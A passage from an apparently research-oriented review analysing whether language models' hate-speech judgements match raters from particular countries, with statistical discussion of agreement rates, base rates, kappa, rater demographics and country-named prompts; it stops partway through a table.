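The studies agree to some extent about India and Singapore. GPT-4 matched Singapore's majority labels least often in Lee and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o usually matched India's least often on memes. In the volunteer study, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with those of the West and South Asian group, which includes both countries, and 0.41 with those of the English-speaking group. But the 0.21 figure probably comes from about 11 people, and adjusting for the number of raters would narrow the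 gap to around 0.1.

The results for China appear to conflict. On English memes, GPT-4o matched the majority label of American raters more often than that of Chinese raters, while GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with those of the Confucian group than with those of the English-speaking group. Both results could be correct. The Chinese raters of the memes were stricter than the American ones, which can lower a model's agreement rate without lowering its correlation. The results also come from two different models, and the Confucian group may have included few people from China.

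Graded ratings cannot be used to test the main finding from majority labels, that the strongest models matched American raters most often. The volunteer study groups Americans, Britons and Australians together, so it cannot show which of them GPT-4 resembles most. Davani and colleagues have a separate North American group, but they did not compare a general language model with it, and it contains 378 Canadians and only 173 Americans.

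## Does the closest country change with the metric or the sample?

The closest country often changes with the metric or the sample, because the top country is usually only slightly ahead. GPT-4 matched American labels more often than British ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and another set of posts might reverse it. The evidence that GPT-4 matches American labels more often than Singaporean ones is much stronger.

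### How base rates limit agreement

A model can't match all of a country's labels if it calls more or fewer items hateful than that country's raters do. Suppose a model calls 45 of 100 memes hateful and a country's majority calls 63 hateful. Even if all 45 are among the 63, the model and the majority still disagree about the other 18, so they agree on at most 82. If $m$ is the model's base rate and $c$ is the country's, the limit is

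$$\text{agreement rate} \le 1 - |m - c|$$

The American labels in Multi3Hate mark 51% of the memes as hateful, and the Chinese labels mark 63%. A model that calls 45% of the memes hateful could therefore match at most 94% of the American labels and 82% of the Chinese ones.

Base rates affect agreement less when a model makes many other mistakes. If the same model picked its 45 memes at random, it would match about 50% of the American labels and 49% of the Chinese ones. The difference in base rates therefore creates a 12-point gap in agreement for a model that makes no avoidable mistakes, but a gap of only about one point for a model that picks at random.

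To correct for this, researchers need to know how often each model used the hate label, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Bui and colleagues reports this. The GitHub repository for Lee and colleagues' dataset, *CREHate* by nlee0212, lists the human labels and the code for running the models, but no saved model answers.

The formula does imply that GPT-4o called between about 32% and 75% of the English memes hateful. The lower bound comes from its 68.7% agreement with the Chinese labels, which puts its base rate within 31.3 points of China's 63%. The upper bound comes from the same calculation with its 75.8% agreement with the American labels.

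Newer models can also use a label much more often than raters do. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic that native speakers of each dialect had labelled for sexism. The model wrongly classed many comments as sexist, including religious advice about modesty. Adding the raters' definition to the prompt reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Smaller models trained on the raters' labels had fairly similar macro-F1 scores but made the opposite mistake, missing implicit sexism. Each comment had raters from only one country, so the study can't rank countries. But when raters from several countries judge the same items, a model that overuses a label will more easily match the strictest raters.

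Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two base rates would produce by chance. Calculating it for GPT-4o requires a base rate, so the table shows approximate kappa values for three possible base rates.

| | Agreement rate | Kappa if GPT-4o calls 35% hateful | Kappa if 45% | Kappa if 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.8% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Germany | 72.2% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
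| Mexico | 69.2% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| China | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| India | 63.1% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The United States comes first and India last for any base rate between 32% and 75%. Only Mexico and China can change places, and China is ahead if GPT-4o used the hate label sparingly.

But kappa also has a ceiling. With a base rate of 45%, a model could reach a kappa of 0.88 with the United States but only 0.65 with China. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful items and its accuracy on harmless ones, has the same problem, with limits of about 94% for the United States and 86% for China.

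Graded scores avoid the ceiling. Researchers can set a separate threshold for each country, so that the model calls as many items hateful as that country's raters do. They can also use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random item the country's majority called hateful has a higher score than a random item the majority didn't. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. However, a platform that follows the model's yes-or-no labels also adopts its threshold, so its users would notice the differences in strictness that these comparisons remove.

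### Only disputed items separate two countries

When two countries' majorities give an item the same yes-or-no label, the model's answer affects its agreement rate with both countries equally. The gap between the two rates therefore depends only on the items where the majorities differ, because the model matches exactly one majority on each of them.

Judging by their distance from the random groups, the American and British majorities agreed on about 82.4% of the 1,580 CREHate posts and disagreed on about 278. GPT-4's agreement with the American majority was 0.98 percentage points higher than with the British majority, a difference of about 15 posts. It therefore matched the American majority on roughly 147 of the disputed posts and the British majority on roughly 131.

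If GPT-4 were equally likely to match either country on each disputed post, one country would still usually lead by chance. The standard deviation of that lead would be the square root of the number of disputed posts, or about 17, so a lead of 15 is less than one standard deviation.

The table applies this calculation to GPT-4 on all the CREHate posts and GPT-4o on the English memes. The results are approximate, do not appear in the papers, and use scores averaged over prompts. Where a paper does not report how often two countries agreed, the table gives the range consistent with the paper's other figures.

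| Model | US lead over | Disputed items | Lead in items | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United Kingdom | 278 | 15 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 278 to 364 | 41 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | South Africa | 278 to 364 | 41 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | Singapore | 278 to 364 | 95 | 5.0 to 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | Germany | 66 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | Mexico | 66 to 99 | 20 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
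| GPT-4o | China | 66 to 99 | 21 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | India | 99 | 38 | 3.8 |

The true standard deviations could be smaller or larger. If a model's answer to a disputed item changes with the prompt, the item counts partly for each country, and the lead varies less by chance. The lead could vary more because the 300 memes use only 45 images, about seven memes per image. If a model tends to match the same country on all the memes with one image, the dataset contains less independent evidence than 300 separate memes would. The calculation also doesn't cover raters recruited in another way.

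Even a lead too large to be chance may reflect how rarely a country's raters call memes hateful. A program that labels nothing hateful would agree with US raters on 24 more memes than with German raters, 12 more than with Mexican raters, 36 more than with Chinese raters and 27 more than with Indian raters. The US leads over Germany and China are smaller with GPT-4o than with this program, so a reluctance to use the hate label could explain them. The US leads over Mexico and India are larger with GPT-4o than with the program.

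India shows why a larger lead needs another explanation. Of the 99 memes that divide American and Indian raters, the Indian majority called about 63 hateful and the American majority about 36. If a model called the same share $b$ of both groups hateful, its American lead would be

$$[36b + 63(1-b)] - [36(1-b) + 63b] = 27(1-2b)$$

This can't be more than 27, even if the model calls none of these memes hateful. GPT-4o's lead was 38, so it must have called a larger share of the memes hateful when only the American majority objected than when only the Indian majority did.

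GPT-4o matched the German majority on 27 more memes than it matched the Indian majority, although raters in the two countries were about equally strict. The two majorities differed on about 94 memes, so this lead is 2.8 standard deviations. Strictness also doesn't explain why GPT-4o matched China more often than India, because Chinese raters were slightly stricter than Indian raters.

### What the papers' significance tests measure

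Both papers test whether differences between countries are significant, using one score per prompt rather than one per post or meme. Bui and colleagues had six agreement rates for each country, one from each prompt, and Lee and colleagues had ten. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks two countries' scores together to test whether one country's scores tend to be higher.

The result shows whether a lead is large compared with the variation between prompts, but not whether it would remain with new items, because every prompt uses the same items. Suppose a model gives identical answers to all six prompts and matches the United States on 220 memes and Germany on 219. All six American scores are higher than all six German scores. A random shuffle could divide the 12 scores into two groups of six in 924 equally likely ways, and only two of these put the six higher scores in one group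 and the six lower scores in the other. The p-value is therefore 2/924, or about 0.002, for a lead of one meme.

Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o on the Spanish memes. It matched 74.7% of the American labels and 72.0% of the German ones, a difference Bui and colleagues report as significant. But this is a lead of only about eight memes among the 66 disputed ones, or one standard deviation by the calculation above. The difference still came out as significant because the scores varied little between prompts, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 points.

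Adding more prompts would make such a result look even stronger without providing any information about other memes. With ten scores per country, as in Lee and colleagues' study, complete separation gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts also aren't independent, since each wording appears twice with the options in a different order.

The test can also miss a large difference. OPT's American lead over Singapore was not significant, although it was about 82 posts, more than four standard deviations by the disputed-post calculation. The rank-sum test doesn't pair the two countries' scores from the same prompt. If some prompts raise both of OPT's scores and others lower both, this variation can hide a consistent difference between the countries. That probably explains OPT's result, but the paper doesn't give the scores for each prompt, which would be needed to check.

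Lee and colleagues compared only each model's highest and lowest scores, which also makes a significant result more likely. Even if all the differences are due to chance, the gap between the highest and lowest of five countries tends to be larger than the gap between two countries chosen in advance.

A test on the posts that two countries label differently would answer the question better. Lee and colleagues used one, the McNemar test, to compare countries' labels. For each pair of countries, it compares the number of posts that only one called hateful with the number that only the other did. These numbers differed significantly for eight of the ten pairs, so CREHate's countries also differ in how strict their raters were. The same test could compare how often a model matches each of two countries on the posts where the countries disagree.

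To compare raters by gender and ethnicity, Alipour and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from the ratings and, for each one, recalculated the difference between two groups' correlations with the model. If the middle 95% of the results included zero, they treated the difference as possibly due to chance. They also used a test designed for two correlations that share a variable, here the model's answers, and corrected for the number of comparisons. In one dataset, the difference between men's and women's correlations changed sign from sample to sample.

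### Restricting the sample to unanimous posts

In CREHate, the closest country often differs between the older and newer posts. It also sometimes changed when Lee and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the posts on which all of a country's raters agreed. Arrows in the table mark these changes.

| Model | All posts | Older posts | Newer posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | United States | United States → United Kingdom |
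| GPT-3.5 | United Kingdom → Australia | Australia → Singapore | United Kingdom → Australia |
| Orca 2 | United Kingdom → South Africa | United States | United Kingdom → Australia |
| Flan-T5 | United Kingdom | United States | Singapore |
| OPT | United States | United States | United States |

The closest country changed in six of the 15 cases, mostly because the leading scores were very close. On GPT-3.5's unanimous posts, for example, Australia scored 85.41% and the United Kingdom 85.22%. For GPT-4 on the newer posts, the United States led the United Kingdom by only about two of 600 posts, so a small change was enough to reverse their order.

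These scores are also harder to compare than the original ones because each country has its own set of unanimous posts. A higher score for Australia may mean that Australian raters agreed on easier posts. GPT-4's gap between the United States and Singapore on unanimous posts (95.25% against 87.11%) would be more convincing if both countries' raters had been unanimous on the same posts.

### Changing the target or the score

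Researchers also have to decide how to combine raters' scores before comparing them with a model's answers. Alipour and colleagues used both the majority vote and the average rounded to the nearest option. If three of five raters choose 0 on a scale from 0 to 2 and the other two choose 2, the majority vote is 0, but the average is 0.8, which rounds to 1. The two methods give the same answer for yes-or-no labels, so this choice wouldn't affect the rankings in CREHate or Multi3Hate. It could affect the correlations from D3CODE, which use majority votes on a five-point scale.

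With rounded averages, the only difference between genders or ethnic groups that appeared in all five datasets was that both models correlated more strongly with White raters than with Black raters. The paper describes the majority-vote results as similar, so the choice between averages and majority votes doesn't seem to have changed its overall conclusion.

The choice of dataset mattered more. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between the correlations with White and Black raters ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 across datasets. Other differences changed direction from one dataset to another. GPT-4o mini's correlation was slightly higher with Hispanic raters than with White raters in one dataset (0.61 against 0.59) but lower in two others. Both models correlated more strongly with women in four datasets and with men in the fifth.

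Alipour and colleagues also point to conflicting findings from one dataset, POPQUORN. Sun and colleagues (2023) found that models' judgements were closer to women's than to men's, while Schäfer and colleagues (2024) did not. The two studies tested different models, so their different measures of resemblance may not be the only reason for the conflict.

The choice of score can change which model ranks first. In May 2024, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues tested ten models on *RTP-LX*, a dataset of toxic text in 28 languages. On toxic prompts, Meta's Llama Guard matched the exact human label more often than any other model. By weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger errors more, it came almost last and GPT-4 Turbo came first. De Wynter and colleagues explain that a model can get many exact matches by repeatedly guessing one label if that label is common. Llama Guard was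 also among the models that least often flagged harmless text, which suggests that it gave few harmful ratings overall.

Comparing answers with the full range of opinions can have a similar effect. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, in which six people labelled each tweet. The team that ranked first when scored against the majority label ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the distribution of labels. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's own experiments, training models on distributions brought their answers closer to raters' on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. A score that gives more weight to contested comments would therefore favour different models.

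These reversals involve models and competition entries, not countries. They show that an overall agreement rate can hide large differences in how systems behave, but not that another score would change a particular country's position in CREHate or Multi3Hate.

### When different scores agree

Liu and colleagues found much more stable results in their survey comparison, which covered 66 countries and regions. For every model, the countries' scores based on Wasserstein distance correlated strongly with those based on mean absolute error and on Jensen-Shannon divergence.

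The country scores also changed little when Liu and colleagues reordered the answer options, gave fewer examples or changed the percentages in the examples. Correlations with the original country scores were between 0.966 and 0.998.

The hate speech results may be less stable for several reasons. Liu and colleagues used three measures, all distances between distributions, and did not compare them with matching labels or correlations. Distances between distributions also agreed on the closest country in the four-post example. Liu and colleagues had answers from more than 1,000 people in each country, rather than a panel of five.

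Two measures can correlate very highly and still rank different countries first. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.8972 with the United States and 0.8948 with Chile, a difference of 0.0024, while its score with Egypt was 0.7855. If the countries' scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 and two measures correlate at 0.99, a country's score on one measure would typically differ by about 0.004 from the value predicted from the other. A difference of that size could easily reverse the order of the United States and Chile, but it would hardly ever move Egypt near the top.

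### Which differences are large enough to trust

The claim that GPT-4 is closer to American than to British raters is not well supported. If GPT-4 continued to match American raters on 53% of the posts on which the two countries' raters disagree, the American lead would reach two standard deviations only after about 7,300 posts like those in CREHate. GPT-4o's closer match to American than to German raters on English memes is also uncertain, but about 700 memes would be enough to test it by the same standard. Researchers could save effort by having models judge only the items on which the two countries' raters disagree.

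For GPT-4, the first-placed country's leads over Australia and South Africa are borderline. A lead of two standard deviations would arise by chance in about one comparison in 20, but the first-placed country is compared with four others, which makes at least one such lead more likely. Allowing for four comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.5 standard deviations, which these leads barely reach, if at all. For GPT-4o, the first-placed country's leads over Mexico and China are about the same size.

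The gaps are clearer for countries whose raters agree less with the model. GPT-4's agreement with American raters exceeds its agreement with Singaporean raters by at least five standard deviations, which is far too large a gap to be chance. Base rates could still explain part of it. Researchers could check this by counting the hate labels in CREHate's public data and running a model again to count its own.

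GPT-4o's lead for the United States over India on the English memes is too large for chance or base rates to explain well. The lead was still about 33 memes (3.3 standard deviations) on the Spanish versions, but it fell to about 13 (1.3 standard deviations) on the Hindi versions. That is no more secure than the United States' lead over Germany on the English memes.

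## Is the lean about nationality or about something that goes with it?

GPT-4 matched American majority labels more often than Singaporean ones, by a margin larger than chance would explain, but the two groups of raters in CREHate differed in more than nationality. The American raters were older, mostly White, recruited through a different platform, and more likely to agree with each other. Their greater agreement could account for about half of GPT-4's gap between the two countries. On memes, a similar difference in agreement accounts for very little of GPT-4o's gap between the United States and India. No published study seems to have separated nationality from all the traits that go with it.

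### How much a country's raters agree with each other

When a country's raters often disagree, five other raters could easily have produced a different majority label, so any model will match the label less often. The formula for Krippendorff's alpha is:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how often two raters disagree about the same post, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if their labels had nothing to do with the post. If about half of all labels are "hate", $D_e$ is about 0.5. In that case, the American alpha of 0.462 means that pairs of American raters disagreed on roughly 27% of posts on average, compared with roughly 33% for Singaporean raters, whose alpha was 0.344.

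GPT-4's agreement rates follow almost the same order as the alphas that Lee and colleagues report.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.462 | 0.425 | 0.408 | 0.351 | 0.344 |
| GPT-4's agreement rate | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| Rate expected from alpha alone | 81.4% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 78.7% | 78.5% |

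The last row is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper. It uses alpha to work out how often five raters would split five to nil, four to one or three to two, assuming that half of all labels are "hate" and that opinion varies from post to post according to a beta distribution. By this estimate, the five American raters were unanimous on about 46% of posts and the five Singaporeans on about 34%. In the test by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o matched the majority on 94% of tweets split five to nil, 81% of those split four to one and 60% of those split three to two, and the estimate then uses these rates.

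If the countries differed only in alpha, GPT-4's match rate would have been about 3 points higher for the United States than for Singapore, but the actual gap was 6 points. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the expected and actual gaps were almost the same (0.9 and 1.0 points). GPT-4 scored within about two points of the estimate for every country except Singapore, where it scored almost four points below it. Differences in alpha may therefore be enough to explain the small gaps among the other four countries, but they don't fully explain Singapore's low score.

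Higher agreement among raters should help every model that does better than chance, though it helps weak models less. But GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 matched Singaporean labels more often than American ones, so agreement alone can't determine the order.

In Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues report inter-rater alphas of 0.469 for the United States, 0.454 for Germany, 0.432 for China, 0.402 for India and 0.390 for Mexico. The American raters were again the most consistent. But GPT-4o matched the Mexican labels on English memes more often than the Chinese or Indian labels, even though the Mexican raters were the least consistent. The same estimate gives the United States a lead of less than 2 points over India, but the actual lead was almost 13.

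### The check on unanimous posts

Lee and colleagues found that on posts where a country's raters were unanimous, GPT-4 still matched American labels more often than Singaporean ones (95.25% against 87.11%). They conclude that the bias comes from the model, not from the quality of the labels.

The gap on unanimous posts is 8 points, larger than the gap on all posts, and it appears in both parts of the dataset. On the older, mostly North American posts, GPT-4 matched 96.2% of the unanimous American labels and 87.2% of the unanimous Singaporean ones. On the newer posts, it matched 93.4% and 87.0%.

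However, the unanimous posts differ by country. The American ones may be mainly blatant cases and the Singaporean ones subtler.

Five raters can also agree by chance when the wider population is divided, and this happens more often in a country with a low alpha. Under the same assumptions as before, a sixth American rater would agree with a unanimous American panel about 91% of the time, compared with about 86% for a sixth Singaporean and a unanimous Singaporean panel. So a model that matched each country's raters as well as a sixth rater from that country would still show a gap of 4 to 5 points.

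The other models' results are some evidence that Singapore's unanimous posts were not simply harder. GPT-3.5 matched 85.1% of Singapore's unanimous labels and 82.6% of the American ones, and Flan-T5 also did slightly better on Singapore's. Orca 2 and OPT did worse on Singapore's, as GPT-4 did. If Singapore's posts were harder for every model, all five should have scored lower on them, although differences in how strict the models and raters were could have hidden the effect for some models.

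Using only posts on which each country's raters all agreed would not solve the problem. The comparison would then depend on posts that all five Americans rated one way and all five Singaporeans rated the other, and there are probably very few of those.

### Who the raters were

Lee and colleagues recruited raters wherever they could find enough of them, which left the countries' panels different in several ways.

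| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Mechanical Turk | Prolific | Prolific | Prolific | Tictag |
| Number of raters | 166 | 405 | 216 | 173 | 103 |
| Aged under 30 | 3% | 30% | 55% | 74% | 62% |
| White | 87% | 89% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Liberal or moderately liberal | 63% | 59% | 70% | 41% | 36% |

GPT-4 scored highest for the country whose raters came from Mechanical Turk and lowest for the country whose raters came from Tictag. Its scores for the three countries with Prolific raters were within 1.6 points of each other. Differences between platforms could therefore produce much the same ranking as differences between countries.

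On Mechanical Turk, Lee and colleagues accepted only workers with "Masters" status, which marks them as highly experienced. These raters answered "I don't know" about 3% of the time, compared with about 6% to 7% in the other countries. Lee and colleagues suspect that experience explains the difference. Experienced workers may also have learned shared habits from earlier labelling tasks, which would raise their alpha.

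The original labels for the older posts also came from Mechanical Turk workers, in the United States and Canada. If GPT-4's training data included those labels, its judgements may have come to resemble those of North American Mechanical Turk workers in particular. That would not explain its results on the newer posts, where its scores for the United States and the United Kingdom were almost equal and well above Singapore's.

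Singapore had the fewest raters, so each supplied about 77 of the final labels on average, compared with about 20 in the United Kingdom. A few raters with unusual views could therefore affect Singapore's majority labels more than the United Kingdom's.

With only five countries to compare, many traits rank them in nearly the same order. GPT-4 tended to score higher for panels that were older, more often White or more liberal, so the scores alone can't show which of these traits matters. Lee and colleagues found that labels differed significantly by country, race, gender and education, but not by the other traits they tested. The race result partly repeats the country result, though, because every Singaporean rater was Asian and most South African raters were Black.

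Bui and colleagues recruited all their raters on Prolific, so a difference between platforms can't explain GPT-4o's results on memes. American raters also had the highest alpha in that study, which suggests that Masters status is not the only reason for American raters' consistency in CREHate. Still, Prolific users in India may be less typical of their country than those in the United States.

### What predicts a match between a model and a rater?

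Alipour and colleagues directly compared several explanations, but for gender and ethnicity, not nationality. They pooled 219,359 labels from five datasets and checked whether a model gave exactly the same answer as the rater for each one, which happened about 60% of the time. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a match.

Gender, ethnicity and the dataset together predicted very little, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how much the factors improve the predictions) of 0.015. The second regression added three features of the labelling process:

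- difficulty, meaning how much the raters' answers to a text varied
- sensitivity, meaning how offensive a rater found a text compared with the others who judged it
- within-group agreement, meaning how close a rater's answer was to the average for their gender or ethnic group

The second regression also accounted for how offensive the label was, and the pseudo-R² rose to 0.213. The odds of a match were about 83% lower for texts one standard deviation harder than average than for texts one standard deviation easier than average. The same increase in sensitivity raised the odds by about 65%. The odds were about 11% lower for Black raters than for White raters.

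These results show that the labelling process matters a great deal, but the comparison somewhat overstates its importance because Alipour and colleagues calculated difficulty, sensitivity and agreement from the same labels that the model had to match. A rater whose answers are close to everyone else's is almost certain to match a model that also gives common answers. Part of the rise to 0.213 comes from the offensiveness of the label, which had the largest coefficient and mainly reflects how readily the model calls texts offensive.

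The three features did not explain the gap between Black and White raters either. It grew from about 7% lower odds in the first regression to about 11% lower odds in the second. Prediction can therefore improve a lot without the difference between groups shrinking.

Only two of the three explanations could apply to differences between countries in CREHate. Every country judged every post, so none can have judged harder texts than the others, as Alipour and colleagues worried some groups had. The two that remain possible are sensitivity, which corresponds to differences in base rates, and within-group agreement, which corresponds to differences in alpha.

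### A study that found almost no demographic differences

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* reached a more reassuring conclusion about gender, race and education. It tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on offensiveness, politeness and two sets of toxicity judgements, with three prompts for each task. The strongest predictor of whether a model matched a rater was again how much the human raters disagreed about the text. Leaving that disagreement out of the regression hardly changed the demographic results, so including it had not hidden a larger demographic effect.

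The models' probability of agreeing with each group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. They agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on the texts from the volunteer study by Santy and colleagues. The paper concludes that researchers who use models to label data need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Alipour and colleagues, who used two of the same data sources and found a lower match with Black raters in both. One likely reason is that the other study combined Black, Asian and Hispanic raters into a single non-White group. On the volunteers' texts, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White raters, 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.41 with Black raters, so merging the groups could easily hide the low figure. The two papers also report different shares of White people among the volunteers,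 28% in one and 62% in the other, possibly because the researchers coded ethnicity differently.

Neither paper compared countries, and the small differences in one of them don't imply that differences between countries are small. The probabilities of 0.46 to 0.55 appear to be converted regression coefficients, for which 0.50 means no difference. On that scale, GPT-4's gap between American and Singaporean labels would be about 0.59. But this figure comes from majority labels, which show a shared tendency more clearly than individual answers do.

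### Evidence that culture still matters

Saakyan and colleagues asked whether raters' cultural background still predicts their judgements once age, gender and, where available, ethnicity are known. They assigned raters to the World Values Survey's groups of countries, or cultural zones, and used a multilevel model. For graded ratings, it has this form:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_D D_i + \beta_C C_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

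$H_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of item $j$, $D_i$ is the rater's demographic traits, and $C_i$ is the rater's cultural zone. The term $u_i$ accounts for some raters being stricter than others, $v_j$ accounts for some items being more offensive than others, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without $C_i$ to test whether the cultural zone improved the fit.

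It did in six of the eight datasets. The third column shows how much of the variation between raters the zone explained beyond demographics.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Variation explained by zone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 18.5% | < 0.001 |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 6.5% | 0.005 |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | 4.8% | < 0.001 |
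| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 3.2% | < 0.001 |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% | 0.271 |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1.1% | 0.008 |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1.1% | 0.012 |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | None | 0.581 |

The average is 4.6%, but it falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames. Raters in each culture judged a separate set of images in that dataset, so differences between zones could partly come from the images. CulturalFrames and D3CODE also lack data on ethnicity, so zone may be a proxy for ethnicity in those two datasets.

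The evidence from CREHate is weaker than the p-value of 0.008 suggests. Without demographics in the model, the zone did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.203). All of Singapore's raters were Asian, so the model can separate the effect of Singapore from that of ethnicity only by using the Asian raters elsewhere, about 80 people, mostly in Australia. The model also has no term for the recruitment platform.

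Saakyan and colleagues then looked for items that only one cultural group would probably consider unsafe, using the same four broad groups, or quadrants, as in their tests of language models. About 10% of the items in most datasets qualified, though only about 3% did when they required stronger evidence.

In CREHate, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia share one quadrant, while Singapore and South Africa are each alone in theirs. Of the 174 posts that only one quadrant would probably call hateful, 92 were hateful only to Singapore, 49 only to South Africa and 33 only to the other three countries. A model that followed the other quadrants would disagree with Singapore on all 92.

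Some posts divided the groups the other way. One wished Uganda well in fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of the 15 raters from the core Anglosphere called the post hateful, compared with one of the five Singaporeans.

These analyses show that people from different cultural zones tend to judge content differently even when they share a gender, an age group and sometimes an ethnicity. They don't show that a model's default judgements follow those differences, because the regressions predict human ratings, not how closely a model agrees with each rater.

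### Moral concerns

Nationality may also affect ratings through people's moral values. Davani and colleagues gave D3CODE's raters a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Regional differences in offensiveness ratings remained after they controlled for gender, age and socio-economic status. These regional differences were partly associated with differences in moral concerns, especially care (concern about suffering) and purity (concern about degradation).

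Raters' own moral concerns mattered more to their judgements of offensiveness than the average concerns in their country. Two Brazilians who differ strongly in how much they care about purity may therefore disagree about a comment more than a typical Brazilian and a typical German would. Davani and colleagues also found that the toxicity labels and classifier they tested agreed more closely with people who held certain moral values.

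If Singapore's low score comes from recruiting raters through Tictag, we can infer little about Singaporeans from it. If it comes from a moral concern that is more common in Singapore, the model does match Singaporeans less well on average, but it may match a Singaporean without that concern at least as well as it matches an American. A regression that controls for moral concerns would remove this part of the national difference, even though nationality may matter partly through those concerns.

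However, the questionnaire can't show whether moral concerns influence offensiveness ratings or the reverse. Davani and colleagues measured the two in the same study, and something else, such as religion, could influence both.

### What would separate these explanations?

Researchers would first need to recruit raters in every country through the same platform, and preferably through a second one too. Comparing two American panels from different platforms would show how large a gap can arise without any difference in nationality.

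Researchers would also need more raters from countries where people agree less. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of about eight Singaporean raters would be as reliable as the average of five American ones. Researchers could also report how often two raters from the same country agree, and compare that figure with how often the model agrees with a rater from that country. On CREHate, two raters would agree roughly 73% of the time for Americans and 67% for Singaporeans.

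A dataset must also vary ethnicity and nationality separately, for example by including Chinese raters in both Singapore and Australia, or White raters in both South Africa and the United Kingdom. CREHate barely supports such comparisons. Saakyan and colleagues found no dataset that balanced its raters by cultural background, age, gender and ethnicity together. They recommend balancing raters this way and recording where they were born or have lived longest, since people may report whichever nationality earns them better-paid work.

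The analysis could then combine the two approaches. Alipour and colleagues predicted whether a model matches a rater but did not include country, while Saakyan and colleagues included cultural background but predicted only the ratings. A combined model would be:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{match}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_N N_i + \beta_P P_i + \beta_D D_i + \beta_L L_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

$N_i$ is the rater's country, $P_i$ the platform, $D_i$ the demographic traits and $L_{ij}$ the label the rater gave. If $\beta_N$ stayed large after researchers added the other terms, those traits would not explain the lean. Adding moral concerns to the model would show how much of the remaining difference is associated with them. An earlier version of the paper by Alipour and colleagues also recommends item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty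 and each rater's strictness together.

Each existing dataset allows part of this. In CREHate, researchers could compare the three countries that share a platform, but GPT-4's scores for them hardly differ. Multi3Hate used one platform and shows larger gaps between countries, but its raters saw the memes in different languages. D3CODE used one platform and one language, and it includes moral questionnaire answers from 4,309 people. It lacks data on ethnicity, and only about four people in each region rated each comment. Even so, the ratings from a region's 500 or more raters could still show whether a model's agreement with people depends more on where they live or on what they value.

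## Does naming a country or changing the language shift the resemblance?

Neither naming a country nor changing the language reliably brought a model's judgements closer to those of a country's raters in the tests on CREHate and Multi3Hate. When Lee and colleagues named a country in the prompt, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 6.5% to 8% of the posts, but its agreement with that country's majority labels never rose. A 2024 study of older models reached a more positive conclusion, but its design can't show that the models moved towards one country's raters in particular.

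A model's default judgements might resemble American raters' because the model has learned little about what people elsewhere find hateful, or because it has learned this but does not use it unless asked. Naming a country in the prompt helps to distinguish these explanations. If naming Singapore brings the model's judgements closer to those of Singaporean raters, the model must have some information about their views that it does not use by default, and a platform could reduce the lean towards American raters by changing one line of text. If naming Singapore makes no difference, the model may lack the information, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out.

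### Changed verdicts, closer matches and narrower gaps

Naming a country in the prompt can have three effects that are easy to confuse: it can change some of the model's verdicts, make the model match that country's raters more often, and shrink the gap between the countries it matches best and worst.

With yes-or-no labels, every changed verdict either gains a match with a country's majority label or loses one. If $g$ verdicts gain a match and $l$ lose one, out of $n$ items, then

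$$\text{change in agreement rate} = \frac{g-l}{n}$$

A prompt can change 100 of a model's verdicts without changing its overall agreement with a country's raters, if 50 of the changes create a match and 50 remove one. The gap in agreement between two countries can also narrow while the model matches both less often. If agreement falls from 80% to 74% with the United States and from 74% to 72% with Singapore, the gap shrinks from six points to two.

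### Country names and English posts

Lee and colleagues tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by adding a country to the question, as in "Answer if this post is hate or not in Australia". They compared the answers to each country prompt with the labels from all five countries. The table gives the agreement rates in per cent.

| Country in the prompt | United Kingdom | United States | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
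|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.66 | 80.64 | 78.02 | 78.03 | 74.65 |
| United Kingdom | 79.66 | 80.28 | 77.97 | 77.36 | 73.52 |
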